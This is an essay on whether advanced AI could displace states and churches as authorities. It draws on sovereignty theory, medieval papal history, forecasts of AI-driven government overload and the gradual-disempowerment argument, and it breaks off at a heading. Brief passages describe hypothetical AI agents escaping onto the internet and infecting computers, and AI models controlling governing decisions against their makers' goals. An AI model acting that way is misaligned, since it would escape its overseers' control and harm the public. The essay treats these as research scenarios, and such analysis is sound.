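# Could advanced AI displace states and churches as a source of authority?

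## What sovereignty and authority mean, and what it would take to rival them

Sovereignty is supreme authority within a territory, and in the modern world states hold it. A state makes law for everyone inside its borders, runs courts that decide what the law means, and employs police and soldiers who can make people comply. Churches hold a different kind of authority. They teach doctrine, admit and expel members, and guide the conduct of believers who may live under dozens of governments. States and churches competed in Europe for centuries, and popes claimed the right to depose kings.

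Some writers now expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to produce a new competitor to states. Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in 2023 that technology companies already wield the kind of power that nation-states once kept for themselves, as part of what they called a "technopolar" order. Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, discuss that view but expect companies and governments to cooperate and quarrel over AI without the companies replacing the states. Other writers imagine AI systems that people would obey directly, or a general weakening of government that leaves nobody in charge. Telling these predictions apart requires some old vocabulary.

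### Power, authority, legitimacy and sovereignty

Suppose a county sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour on a road through its hills.

Power is the ability to get things done or to make others comply, whether or not anyone thinks it rightful. A farmer who parks a tractor across the road has power over the traffic. If most drivers follow a navigation app's routes, the company behind the app has power over the traffic too, because it can fill or empty the road by changing one setting. The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that someone can carry out his own will despite resistance, and added that any quality or circumstance might supply it.

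Authority is the standing to issue directives that others treat as binding because of who issued them. A driver who thinks 65 mph is safe still treats 55 as the limit because the county set it, and would do the same with 50 if the county had chosen that. Philosophers call this kind of reason content-independent. Joseph Raz's influential theory is built on the further idea that a binding directive replaces the subject's own weighing of the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) entry distinguishes this practical authority from the theoretical authority of a doctor, whose diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something. A navigation app that warns of ice is like the doctor, and a driver who ignores it may be unwise but has not disobeyed anyone. Much of what people ask AI systems for is advice in this sense, and people can rely on advice every day without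 giving the adviser a right to command them.

Legitimacy has a descriptive and a normative sense. The county is legitimate in the descriptive sense if drivers generally believe it has the right to set the limit, and in the normative sense only if it really has that right. It could be legitimate in the first sense but not the second if drivers willingly accepted a limit from officials who had rigged their own election. Weber used the word descriptively because he wanted to explain why people obey, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) entry. Most political philosophers use it normatively. Surveys and observed behaviour can show whether people regard an AI system as entitled to decide something, but judging whether those people are right requires moral argument.

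Sovereignty is final authority over a territory or people, enforceable and recognised, with no superior inside that domain. The county is not sovereign over its own road, because a legislature gave it the job of setting limits and can take the job back, and a court can strike a limit down. Sovereignty lies where appeals end, with a decision no other body inside the country may overrule. It also restricts what other states may do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry compares recognition by other states to a no-trespassing law. A neighbouring government may think the county's speed limit is too high, but it has no right to change it.

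### The idea of a final authority

The French jurist Jean Bodin gave sovereignty its first systematic treatment in 1576, during a civil war between Catholics and Protestants. Medieval Europe had many overlapping authorities, most with some legal basis but very few supreme. Bodin thought that such an arrangement could not keep the peace and that a commonwealth needed one body from which all human law came. He called its power absolute, meaning that it could make law without the consent of any superior, equal or inferior, though he thought it was still bound by divine and natural law. He also called it perpetual, so he did not count a Roman dictator or a king's regent as sovereign. Either might have complete command, but that power was only temporarily lent to them.

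Thomas Hobbes reached a similar conclusion during England's civil war. In *Leviathan* (1651), he likened the state to an automaton, an artificial creature that people make for their own protection. They make it by covenant, each agreeing with every other to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly. Hobbes called the result a "mortal god". He did not separate effective rule from rightful rule. In his view, whoever protects the people and has their promise of obedience has the right to rule them. By that reasoning, if a company, or conceivably a machine, kept people safe when the state could not, it would become their rightful ruler once they submitted to it. Most later philosophers require more than protection, and many of them require consent or a democratic procedure.

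Real states fit the classical picture of sovereignty poorly. Ford (1998) remarks in *Sovereignty* that the traditional inferences about a sovereign's authority, that it must be absolute, perpetual and indivisible, can be hard to reconcile with how states and legal systems work. Members of the European Union, for example, govern their own defence but settle trade policy jointly. It therefore makes sense to ask who has final authority over each matter separately. A rival could gain final authority over money or speech without gaining it over the army.

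Bodin and Hobbes were mainly concerned with who ought to have the final say. Max Weber (1919), in *Politics as a Vocation*, distinguished states from other bodies by the means they use. He defined a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Others may use force only as far as the state permits, as a licensed security guard does. Because the claim must succeed, this is a factual test, and a government can fail it while still nominally in power. To pass it, rulers need equipment and a staff who will carry out orders, and Weber thought that pay and honour did much to keep the staff loyal.

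Weber thought that lasting rule depends not only on pay and fear but also on a belief that the ruler is entitled to obedience. He sorted the grounds for that belief into tradition, charisma and legal rules. Under tradition, people obey a chief because his family has always held the position. Charisma is devotion to an exceptional person, such as a prophet or a war leader, who loses followers if he goes too long without success. By the same logic, Chinese emperors did public penance for floods and droughts. Legal authority attaches to an office and its rules, so once a county highway engineer leaves the job, drivers no longer have to obey her. Weber warned that real cases mix these types.

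Weber also noted an exception. When a ruler and his armed staff share a clear interest and the population is helpless, the regime can drop even the pretence of being legitimate in its subjects' eyes, though it still has to keep the staff on its side. A would-be rival to the state therefore needs either broad public belief in its legitimacy or the dependable obedience of a small, well-equipped group.

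### How a church's authority differs

*Authority*, an encyclopedia entry on the history of religions, describes authority as "legitimate power to require and receive submission and obedience". That would cover both a parliament and a pope. They differ in what they ask for and what they can do to people who refuse.

A state needs drivers to obey the speed limit, whether or not they agree with it, but a church asks for belief. It declares which doctrines are true and appeals to the conscience, where police cannot check compliance. Many churches also administer sacraments, rites such as baptism and communion through which believers expect to receive God's grace. These churches reserve most sacraments to ordained clergy, who can therefore withhold them. Excommunication cuts a member off from the sacraments, and by itself it troubles only people who value them. Church membership also continues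 across borders, so a Catholic who moves from Poland to Brazil comes under a different government but remains under the same pope.

In the Investiture Controversy, a pope used authority of this kind to force a king to submit. In the eleventh century German kings chose bishops and invested them with ring and staff, the signs of spiritual office. Bishops also governed land and supplied troops, so choosing them let a king choose much of his own administration. Pope Gregory VII moved against the practice in 1075. In January 1076 King Henry IV and his bishops declared that Gregory was no longer pope. Gregory replied by excommunicating Henry and releasing his subjects from their oaths to him.

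Gregory had no army that could march into Germany, but he did not need one because a group of German princes already wanted to be rid of Henry and now had a respectable reason. They told Henry they would abandon him unless he obtained absolution within a year of the sentence. In January 1077 he crossed the Alps and stood for three days as a penitent outside the castle of Canossa, where Gregory was staying, until the pope relented.

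Gregory's victory did not last. In March 1080 he excommunicated Henry again and recognised a rival king, Rudolf of Rheinfelden. The second excommunication had much less effect than the first, and Rudolf died of battle wounds that October. Henry took Rome in 1084 and installed his own pope, and Gregory died in exile the next year. A later pope and emperor settled the dispute at Worms in 1122. The emperor gave up investing bishops with the ring and staff but kept the right to grant them their lands and secular powers.

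States have had rivals that were not states. Gregory's power depended on recognition, and on armed men who found it convenient to act on his word. But he did not face a modern state. Henry shared his kingdom with princes who had their own troops and courts, and neither man held supreme authority in Bodin's sense. When the Peace of Westphalia ended the Thirty Years War in 1648 and confirmed that princes controlled religion in their own lands, Pope Innocent X condemned the treaties as null and void for all time. The princes ignored him. Historians dispute whether Westphalia founded the system of sovereign states, but by then a papal sentence could no longer force a German ruler to seek the pope's forgiveness, as Henry had.

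### Three claims about AI

The prediction that AI will displace existing authorities can mean that people obey an AI system, that its owners become a power in their own right, or that authority breaks up and nothing replaces it.

If people obeyed the system itself, drivers and county officials on the hill road would treat a speed limit as binding because the AI had set it. Srivastava and Bullock consider AI models that exercise control over governing decisions, sometimes against the goals of the organisations that made them. Many cases that sound like obedience to the system fall short of it. If the county reads the system's recommendation and votes for it, the county has made the decision. If a legislature hands the whole job of setting limits to the system, the system holds that power on loan, as Bodin's regent did. It would have authority of its own only if people went on obeying it after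 the legislature had withdrawn the power, and it would be beyond the legislature's control if no one could withdraw that power.

Under rule by the owners, nobody need think that the software has any standing, because the people who direct it give the orders. But market power alone would not give those people authority in Weber's sense. A big bank may be able to force other banks into a cartel because of its strong market position, and Weber declined to call that authority. It would become authority if the bank's managers gave the others orders, supervised their execution, and could expect obedience whatever the orders contained. He admitted that the steps between the two are gradual, as they are between ordinary debt and debt slavery. A navigation company that refuses to steer lorries away from a village has shown that it has power over the county, but not that the county takes its orders.

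Companies can also gain power without taking it from states. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, sort the dealings between AI companies and governments by whether each side strengthens or weakens the other. Companies sell surveillance systems and military technology that strengthen states, and states give companies subsidies and protection from antitrust law. Because both can grow more powerful at once but cannot both have the final say on the same question, a company's growing wealth and reach are weak evidence that it is displacing anyone.

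The phrase "sovereign AI" adds to the confusion. Governments use it for AI built on their own infrastructure, because they worry about relying on foreign suppliers. A French government commission warned in 2024 that the country's lag in AI was undermining its sovereignty. The worry is reasonable, but a state can depend on a supplier without being subject to it. Bodin held that weak princes who placed themselves under a stronger prince's protection remained sovereign, since the protector had gained no right to command them. A state that rents its AI from abroad is in a similar position until the supplier starts attaching orders to the service and the state has to follow them.

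When authority fragments, no single body's rules hold for everyone, as on a road where some drivers follow the signs, others follow different apps, and the police have stopped trying to enforce the rules. *AI World Order* (2025) argues that AI concentrates power in large technology companies and helps authoritarian governments watch their citizens, but also equips non-state groups and fragments the supply of information. It concludes that state sovereignty is eroding and that new, competing authorities are replacing it. The second conclusion needs its own evidence. When the medieval church lost its worldly powers, princes took them over, and the princes already had courts, revenue and soldiers. Where no such body exists, a government can weaken for decades without anyone inheriting its authority. Falling trust in parliaments or priests therefore doesn't by itself show that people are ready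 to obey a machine or the company that runs it.

The claims are also in tension. If a handful of companies control the strongest AI, rule by owners becomes more plausible and fragmentation less so. The reverse is true if AI is cheap and widely available.

### Four tests

One can distinguish a rival authority from a strong influence by asking who makes the final decisions, who can enforce them, who is recognised as entitled to make them, and whether the decision-maker could be replaced.

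We can tell who has the last word only when there is disagreement. A minister who regularly accepts an AI system's advice may be deferring to it or may simply find it correct, so the informative case is the one where she thinks it is wrong. An authority can rely on other people for enforcement, as Gregory did, but someone has to be willing and able to act. Recognition depends on what citizens, officials, believers and other states accept, not on what they ought to accept, so it is a form of descriptive legitimacy. The replacement condition comes from Bodin's point about lent power. If a parliament can dismiss a minister, or a ministry can drop a supplier and carry on working, the parliament or ministry still has the final say. A right to dismiss would count for little if nobody could exercise it in practice.

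Each claim about AI predicts different answers.

| Test | People obey the AI itself | The AI's owners become an independent power | Authority fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word | The system's directive stands when people object | The owners' decision stands when a government objects | No decision is final |
| Enforcement | Officials, followers or machines carry out the directive | The owners can make others comply, and the state cannot stop them | Nobody can enforce a rule on everyone |
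| Recognition | People believe the system is entitled to decide | People or governments accept the owners' right to decide | No claimant has general acceptance |
| Replacement | Nobody can withdraw its role or switch to another system | No government, court or board can remove the owners | There is no settled office to fill |

A claimant may pass some tests and fail others. In 1076, Gregory had wide recognition but almost no troops in Germany. In 1084, Henry held Rome, but much of Europe rejected the pope he had installed there. Any AI rival would most likely begin with this kind of partial success, which can be serious even when it falls well short of sovereignty.

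AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. As of December 2026, they often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they can work in large teams. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers make the strongest models that anyone can download and run, which are some months behind the American ones. Few companies can compete at the top, partly because the best models are expensive to build. They require scarce specialists and vast amounts of data and computing power, which, as Srivastava and Bullock point out, favours very large firms.

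## The argument that widely available AI outgrows governments' ability to govern

The case for fragmentation assumes that almost anyone can use capable AI. The economist Samuel Hammond explored where that might lead in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where he works. He thinks people worry too much about what AI will do directly and too little about what it will do to institutions. Discussions of internet safety in the early 2000s similarly focused on identity theft and cybercrime, and missed the uprisings that the internet would help people organise a decade later.

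Hammond begins by imagining that everyone could buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop minding nudity, or they could wear lead underwear and rebuild their walls, or the government could ban the glasses and inspect everyone's spectacles. A simple agreement not to use them would soon fail, because each person gains by owning a pair whatever the others do. He calls this barely a metaphor, since AI can already locate people in a room from the way their bodies disturb a Wi-Fi signal.

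*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025), written for scholars of public administration, develops the argument. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

### The narrow corridor

Both works rely on a framework from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which liberty survives only in a narrow corridor between two kinds of state. An absent Leviathan is too weak to keep order or protect rights, and a despotic Leviathan is too strong for society to restrain. In the corridor, the state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

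A weaker central government does not always mean a freer people. Hammond's examples are Switzerland and Afghanistan, which both have mountains and strong local loyalties. The 26 Swiss cantons run many of their own affairs, yet the law holds throughout the country. In Afghanistan, terrain and clan ties kept the state weak, which gave the Taliban an opening to supply order as a last resort.

Bullock and colleagues argue that the corridor is narrow partly because officials and social groups keep trying to gain power. The right balance also differs between countries, so one country cannot simply copy another's constitution. A new technology can upset a balance that had held for decades. Factories, for example, brought workers together, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted by creating social insurance and formal collective bargaining.

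AI strengthens both governments and the people they govern. Police can use it to watch every camera in a city, and smugglers can use it to invent companies and identities. The country moves towards despotism if the state gains more, and the state becomes less able to govern if everyone else does. A government can also become harsher towards some people while losing track of others. For example, the American tax agency audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because simple software can check their returns, while rich people's returns are too complicated for that software.

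### Private substitutes for public services

Much of Hammond's case depends on transaction costs, the time and money people spend finding one another, bargaining, and making sure everyone keeps the bargain. The economist Ronald Coase used them to explain why companies exist. A manager can hire staff and give them instructions instead of negotiating a new contract for every task.

Hammond thinks governments exist for similar reasons. A factory that wanted to pay everyone downwind for the right to pollute would have to strike thousands of deals, so the government taxes the pollution instead. If AI agents could do the bargaining and monitoring for almost nothing, private deals would become practical where only a government rule works today. He forecasts that in the 2030s neighbourhoods will run their own surveillance networks, families will leave state schools for AI tutors, and businesses will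 take disputes to AI arbitrators that rule in an afternoon.

Hammond uses ride-hailing as an example of how this might happen. Uber and Lyft connected riders directly with drivers, and customer ratings partly replaced licensing. He writes that taxis' share of trips in New York fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. He describes this as a small regime change, in which private platforms took over from a public commission in governing the market.

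But the city could still regulate Uber after the company had replaced most of the regulated taxi service. In 2018 New York's council froze most new licences for ride-hailing cars and required the taxi commission to set minimum pay for their drivers. Authority would fragment only if regulators also lost the ability to enforce their rules on such substitutes.

The private substitutes might not feel much freer than the state. Casinos count their customers' drinks, and employers monitor work by the second. Hammond answers that people can leave a private organisation whose terms they dislike, but this is true only if they can afford to go somewhere else.

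### Activity that officials cannot see

Governments can tax and regulate only what they can measure. The political scientist James C. Scott called being measurable in this way "legibility", and described registers of births and deaths as a way for states to make their people legible. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to set off a "legibility arms race". Officials could analyse far more data than they do now, but individuals could use AI agents to build intricate financial structures or invent convincing identities. Billions of agents making ordinary transactions could also produce more activity than any office can follow.

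Digital money has already made law enforcement easier in some ways and harder in others. Electronic payments leave records that cash does not, and they have helped suppress black markets in countries such as India. Bitcoin gave money launderers a new tool, even though its ledger of transactions is public.

AI can also expose conduct that officials used to overlook. In 2022 Tesla recalled driving software that rolled slowly through stop signs. The software had learned this from human drivers, who often do it at empty junctions and rarely get a ticket. When software does it, regulators can see every instance and have the manufacturer change the whole fleet. They have no comparable way to correct an anonymous agent running on someone's laptop. Officials may therefore gain the most control over people and companies that use well-known, registered products, and lose control over those who deliberately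 hide.

### Courts and agencies under a flood of filings

A denial-of-service attack shuts down a website by sending it more requests than it can answer. Hammond predicted in 2023 that AI would do much the same to regulators, and that AI-assisted lawsuits would overwhelm the courts in the early 2030s. This could happen without anyone intending harm, if many people file more because filing has become easy.

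A hypothetical benefits agency can decide 10,000 cases a year and receives 8,000, so it keeps up. Then AI makes it so that an application takes almost no effort to write, and 40,000 arrive each year, so the backlog grows by 30,000 a year. If the agency takes cases in order, someone who applies at the end of the first year waits three years for a decision, and someone who applies at the end of the third year waits nine.

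| Situation (illustrative) | Cases filed a year | Cases the agency can decide a year | Backlog after one year | Backlog after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Filing becomes nearly free | 40,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| The agency doubles its staff | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| The agency automates | 40,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0 |
| It automates and filings rise again | 60,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |

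The people who would have applied anyway suffer most. They are now a fifth of the queue, so they receive about 2,000 decisions a year instead of 8,000. The agency cannot just discard the other 32,000 applications, because some will come from people with good claims who had never managed to fill in the form.

Automation solves the original problem if the software decides well, but quicker decisions may attract more applications. Appeals can also become the new bottleneck. Suppose applicants may appeal to a human, and each appeal takes as long as a case did before automation. The old staff could then handle appeals against only a quarter of the 40,000 automated decisions. AI makes appeals as easy to write as applications, so more than a quarter of applicants might well appeal. The agency could abolish human appeals, but its officials would then have handed the decisions to the software.

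American federal courts show the early stages of such a flood. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase came mainly in cases that require a well-organised account of the facts, such as consumer credit disputes, and was almost absent in patent law. These cases also generated more work. By mid-2025, the number of motions, responses, orders and other entries from their first 180 days was 158% above the pre-AI average. Unlike an agency that can hire more clerks, the federal courts need Congress to create more judgeships.

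The number of suits by people without lawyers has kept rising. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports 27,370 in 2023, 41,490 in 2025, and 29,323 in 2026 as of May. Defendants have to respond to these suits too. The employers' law firm Fisher Phillips counted a 49% rise in self-represented employment suits in 2025, according to *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026).

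So far, the increase in lawsuits has been much smaller than the fivefold jump in the example. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) compared the quarters before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Suits by people without lawyers rose by 54.7%, but suits by people with lawyers fell slightly, and the total rose by only 2.9%. Complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more law than other self-represented complaints, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% versus 53.6%). AI seems to have helped people file suits without helping them win, though judges still have to spend time on weak complaints.

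How much of the surge AI caused is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that the numbers began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Household debt was growing, and people behind on their credit card bills cannot afford a lawyer. In 2025 the federal government also cut back its consumer and civil rights enforcement, which left more people to sue for themselves. Shah and Levy agree that their evidence is descriptive and does not prove causation. Cohen-Sasson's trend lines suggest that AI played a role, because the self-represented share rose by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterwards. But the trend lines cannot separate the effect of AI from that of other changes in the same years.

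AI-text detectors alone cannot settle the matter. Shah and Levy's detector found AI-written text in 18% of a sample of early-2026 complaints. But Stanford researchers found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. After recalibrating their method with filings that cited invented cases, which almost certainly involved AI, they found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined there.

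Some judges have begun to push back against AI filings. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to them (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). In November, a Florida appeals court went further and barred a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more on his own behalf in his case, after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with AI filings (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*).

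These courts were short of time, but they still had their full authority and used it to keep people out. If such bans become common, people with good claims will also be denied a hearing. Hammond expects overloaded courts to push more disputes into private arbitration. Courts would then do less, but winners would still need them to enforce an arbitrator's award when the loser refuses to pay.

### Small groups and the monopoly of force

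If cheap weapons let small groups defy the police and army, they threaten the monopoly of force by which Weber defined the state. Hammond expects few people to misuse AI this way, but he thinks a few would be enough. On 11 September 2001, for example, nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people and changed how everyone else travels. He forecasts that in the 2040s private cities will scan the air for drone swarms, and militias will roam the countryside between them.

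Sims (2026), in *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, bases a similar argument on two attacks from June 2025. Ukraine sent drones deep into Russia hidden in cargo trucks, and they hit targets as far away as Siberia. The drones used AI trained on photographs of a bomber in a Ukrainian museum to recognise Russian bombers and find their weakest points. Twelve days later, Israel launched drones from inside Iran to destroy radar and missile sites just before a bombing campaign. Distance from the border used to protect a country's bases and power stations, but now a truck driver can unknowingly deliver a weapon to them.

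Sims expects fragile states to lose control of whole regions, where companies or warlords might take over. The Hudson's Bay Company once governed much of what is now Canada with its own laws and militias, though its authority came from a British grant.

However, states carried out both attacks. Ukraine and Israel had intelligence services that could plan and supply a secret operation abroad, which a small armed group would find much harder to copy than the drones. Sims also concedes that the Ukrainian raid did not change the fighting at the front. Bateman and Feldstein (2026) observe in *Every War Is Now a Drone War* that states and armed groups are both racing to mass-produce drones and working on ways to protect them. Severini (2026) draws a different lesson from robotic warfare in *War by Other Means*, arguing that states will come to depend less on their citizens and more on the firms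 that build the machines.

A group that can blow up a substation may not be able to run a town. But authority could fragment without any group winning if attacks were frequent enough to stop the government from enforcing its rules, which is more likely in Yemen than in France.

Hammond expects cyberattacks to have a more mixed effect. He imagines AI agents escaping onto the internet and infecting computers, after which governments rush to nationalise telecommunications and computing infrastructure. This would leave states with more control than they had before.

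### Why governments might adopt AI too slowly

All these mechanisms would do less damage if officials adopted AI as quickly as everyone else. Hammond doubts that they will, at least in the United States, where procurement rules, judicial review and resistance from public-sector unions slow reform. Constitutional rights also restrict the government more than they do private companies. Even if AI could detect lies almost perfectly, a prosecutor could not force a suspect to take the test. But an employer could secretly run the same software on a recorded job interview, and a law against it would be hard to enforce.

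The American government listed more than 1,000 uses of AI in 2023. According to Bullock and colleagues, most of them produced or simplified data or helped officials make decisions, and none involved agents carrying out varied and complex work by themselves. Bullock and colleagues also describe a tax department that adopted software to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms it flagged did not exist, but the department still acted late and inconsistently because nobody had set up a procedure for dealing with the flags.

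The gap might be narrower than Hammond suggests, since many businesses also struggle to fit AI into old systems, and some employers restrict its use. He predicts this collapse for a government that "evolves minimally or not at all", and one that adapts faster could avoid much of it.

### What happened after the printing press

Hammond assumes by default that widely available AI will be at least as destabilising as the printing press. His main example is the English Civil War, which began in 1642. Printing helped religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church of England, and it made people more aware of neighbours who disagreed with them. Parliament meanwhile challenged the king and had him executed in 1649.

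Hammond acknowledges that the war had many causes. The timing also fits his argument only loosely, because the press was about two centuries old when the war broke out. He explains the delay by saying that printed output took off only then, but a cause that may take two hundred years to act gives little guidance about the 2030s. He also dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they broke down in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced them. In 1643 Parliament tried to regain control of the press by bringing licensing back.

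The larger difficulty is that Europe's patchwork of kingdoms and principalities eventually gave way to states with standing armies and professional tax collectors. Hammond himself writes that the press "ultimately drove the consolidation of the modern nation-state". Printing made dissent easier to spread, but it also made administrative records easier to keep. Sims notes that even the Catholic Church, which lost much of Europe to the Reformation, became more centralised and professional in response.

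Hammond cites a later example that supports the same point. The economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso studied the spread of railways and telegraphs across the United States between 1817 and 1905. These technologies let politicians monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew.

The analogy with printing therefore supports a forecast of upheaval in which particular rulers and churches may lose their positions, but it gives little support to the idea that states in general will fade. Hammond can reach that conclusion only if AI differs from printing, and he thinks it does. He argues that large states won because central rule was the most efficient way to coordinate millions of people, and that AI agents could make small groups almost as efficient. But he also argues that small jurisdictions tend to merge or be conquered, because a larger neighbour can field a bigger army,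 and he forecasts that strong states will use AI to conquer failed ones.

### The temptation to clamp down

Hammond worries as much about how governments will react as about their weakness. He warns that governments may want to "clamp down in a totalitarian fashion" once AI seems to endanger their sovereignty. China's leaders studied the Arab Spring and increased their surveillance of the internet. The United States expanded its surveillance powers after the 2001 attacks and kept many of them long after the fear had subsided. A government that felt it was losing control of its courts or its streets would have a stronger motive than either country had. Sims expects fragile states around the world to break up while rich ones become police states.

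Hammond proposes that governments use AI themselves before they reach that point. He wants them to give up functions that the technology has made obsolete and to agree with their citizens on new limits to state power. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, he pointed to Estonia, whose government works partly like a set of online services that other software can connect to.

The remedy carries the danger he wants to avoid, because a government could use the software that reads 40,000 benefit applications to read 40,000 people's letters. Bullock and colleagues therefore recommend that governments adopting AI also require human oversight of automated decisions and use encryption methods that let officials analyse data without seeing the underlying records. A parliament will find it easier to build these restraints into a new system than to impose them later on an agency that has come to depend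 on working without them.

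## The argument that governments keep their offices but stop making the decisions

A government could adopt AI quickly enough to avoid the breakdown that Hammond fears and still stop answering to its citizens. Elections would continue and parliament would keep meeting, but ministers might have little reason left to care what voters wanted, or they might be signing decisions that software had in effect made.

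Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, call the wider process gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces human participation. They argue that a long series of ordinary improvements in AI could remove people's influence as completely as the sudden takeover that writers on AI risk have more often imagined, and that people might never get it back.

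### Why governments have needed their people

Citizens influence the state directly by voting. Kulveit and colleagues think they also have a less visible influence, because a state needs people to earn the wages it taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars. A ruler who treats them too badly risks losing their money or their obedience.

Charles I of England governed for eleven years without a parliament. He called one in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots, and its members used this to extract concessions. Soldiers have similar leverage over rulers. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

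The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho explains the welfare state in much the same way. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), he argues that industrialisation destroyed traditional ways of living, and that the advanced economies built pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance to prevent socialist revolution. Elites would lose that motive if AI and robots could do the producing, inventing and fighting. They might then dismantle public education and see no reason to support a universal basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. One of his precedents is the samurai, who lost their place in society once conscripted peasants had modern rifles. But rifles made the peasants more useful to the Japanese state, and robot soldiers would not make either group more useful.

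Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named this loss of incentive in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that powerful people invest in everyone else partly because healthy, educated workers make them richer, and that they will stop investing once AI can do the work.

Citizens could keep every legal right and still put less pressure on their government when they hold a general strike. Imagine two states that each collect 10 billion a month. The first gets 80% of its revenue from wages and household spending. OECD members, most of them rich countries, get roughly that share on average from taxes on personal income, social security contributions and taxes on goods and services. The second state gets only 20% from those sources and the rest from companies that run on AI. If a general strike halves what each government collects from wages and spending, the first loses 4 billion a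 month and the second loses 1 billion.

| Illustrative figures | State that draws 80% from wages and spending | State that draws 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly revenue | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| Part that comes from wages and spending | 8 billion | 2 billion |
| Monthly loss during the strike | 4 billion | 1 billion |
| Loss as a share of revenue | 40% | 10% |
| Time that a reserve of 12 billion would cover the loss | 3 months | 12 months |

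If the strikers want better pensions that would cost 6 billion a year, the first government would lose that much in six weeks, so it has good reason to settle. The second could hold out for six months before losing as much, and few strikers can go that long without pay. The strike would probably also close the first government's ports and tax offices, while the second might keep its own open with software.

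The strikers in the second state can still vote the government out, but a government that loses an election leaves office partly because staying would bring strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient soldiers. If it could withstand all of these, its departure would depend much more on whether it chose to respect the result.

### How the changes reinforce one another

When people lose influence in one area, they are less able to resist losing it in others. Suppose companies replace most of their staff with AI. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the companies have more money to spend on lobbying. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment people see, which affects what they ask of politicians. Politicians then have weaker reasons to protect jobs, so companies replace more staff.

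In the past, a cultural movement that taught its members not to work or have children tended to run out of money or people. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an otherwise sceptical essay on the AI Alignment Forum, credits Kulveit and colleagues with noticing that AI could remove this limit. If machines did the work, an ideology could thrive even if it was bad for the people who held it.

Governments could stop making the decisions without anyone wanting that outcome. A ministry that has people review every file is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. A general who insists on human approval of each strike may lose to one who has dropped that requirement. A manager can close a harmful department, but she will struggle to give up a harmful practice that all her competitors have adopted. Deliberate seizures of power are also a danger, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

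Competition is also why Kulveit and colleagues think solving alignment would not be enough. Alignment means making an AI system reliably act as its developers or users intend. An AI that helps a company cut its wage bill, as the company intends, is aligned, but a million such systems could still leave most people without bargaining power.

*Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, disputes this argument on the grounds that AIs are unlikely to collude against people. A lone individual already has almost no bargaining power against a society united against him, but societies rarely unite that way. Chinese and American AIs would have trouble joining forces, and cheap copies of leading models should keep ownership widely spread. The post also questions whether humans were ever in control.

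These are good reasons to doubt a conspiracy among AIs, but Kulveit and colleagues describe pressure from competition, which having many competing AIs could make worse. The lone individual is also safer today than the comparison suggests, because millions of other people have reasons to defend the courts and the vote that protect him.

The Alignment Forum essay objects more convincingly that if AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners would also do most of the buying, so companies would have to make things that humans want. Power would then concentrate in a small group of owners, executives and officials, but humans would still hold it. The essay argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies are unlikely to lose control by accident, because aligned AI would warn them and help them reach agreements. It estimates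 that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

That estimate is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is persuasive. The argument about states still largely holds, because a citizen whom the government can ignore is little better off if somebody else still controls it. The essay is less convincing in suggesting that a slow process gives people time to respond, because they would have to use the votes, taxes and strikes that were losing their force. They would do best to act early, when the problem still looked small.

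### What happened in states that live on oil

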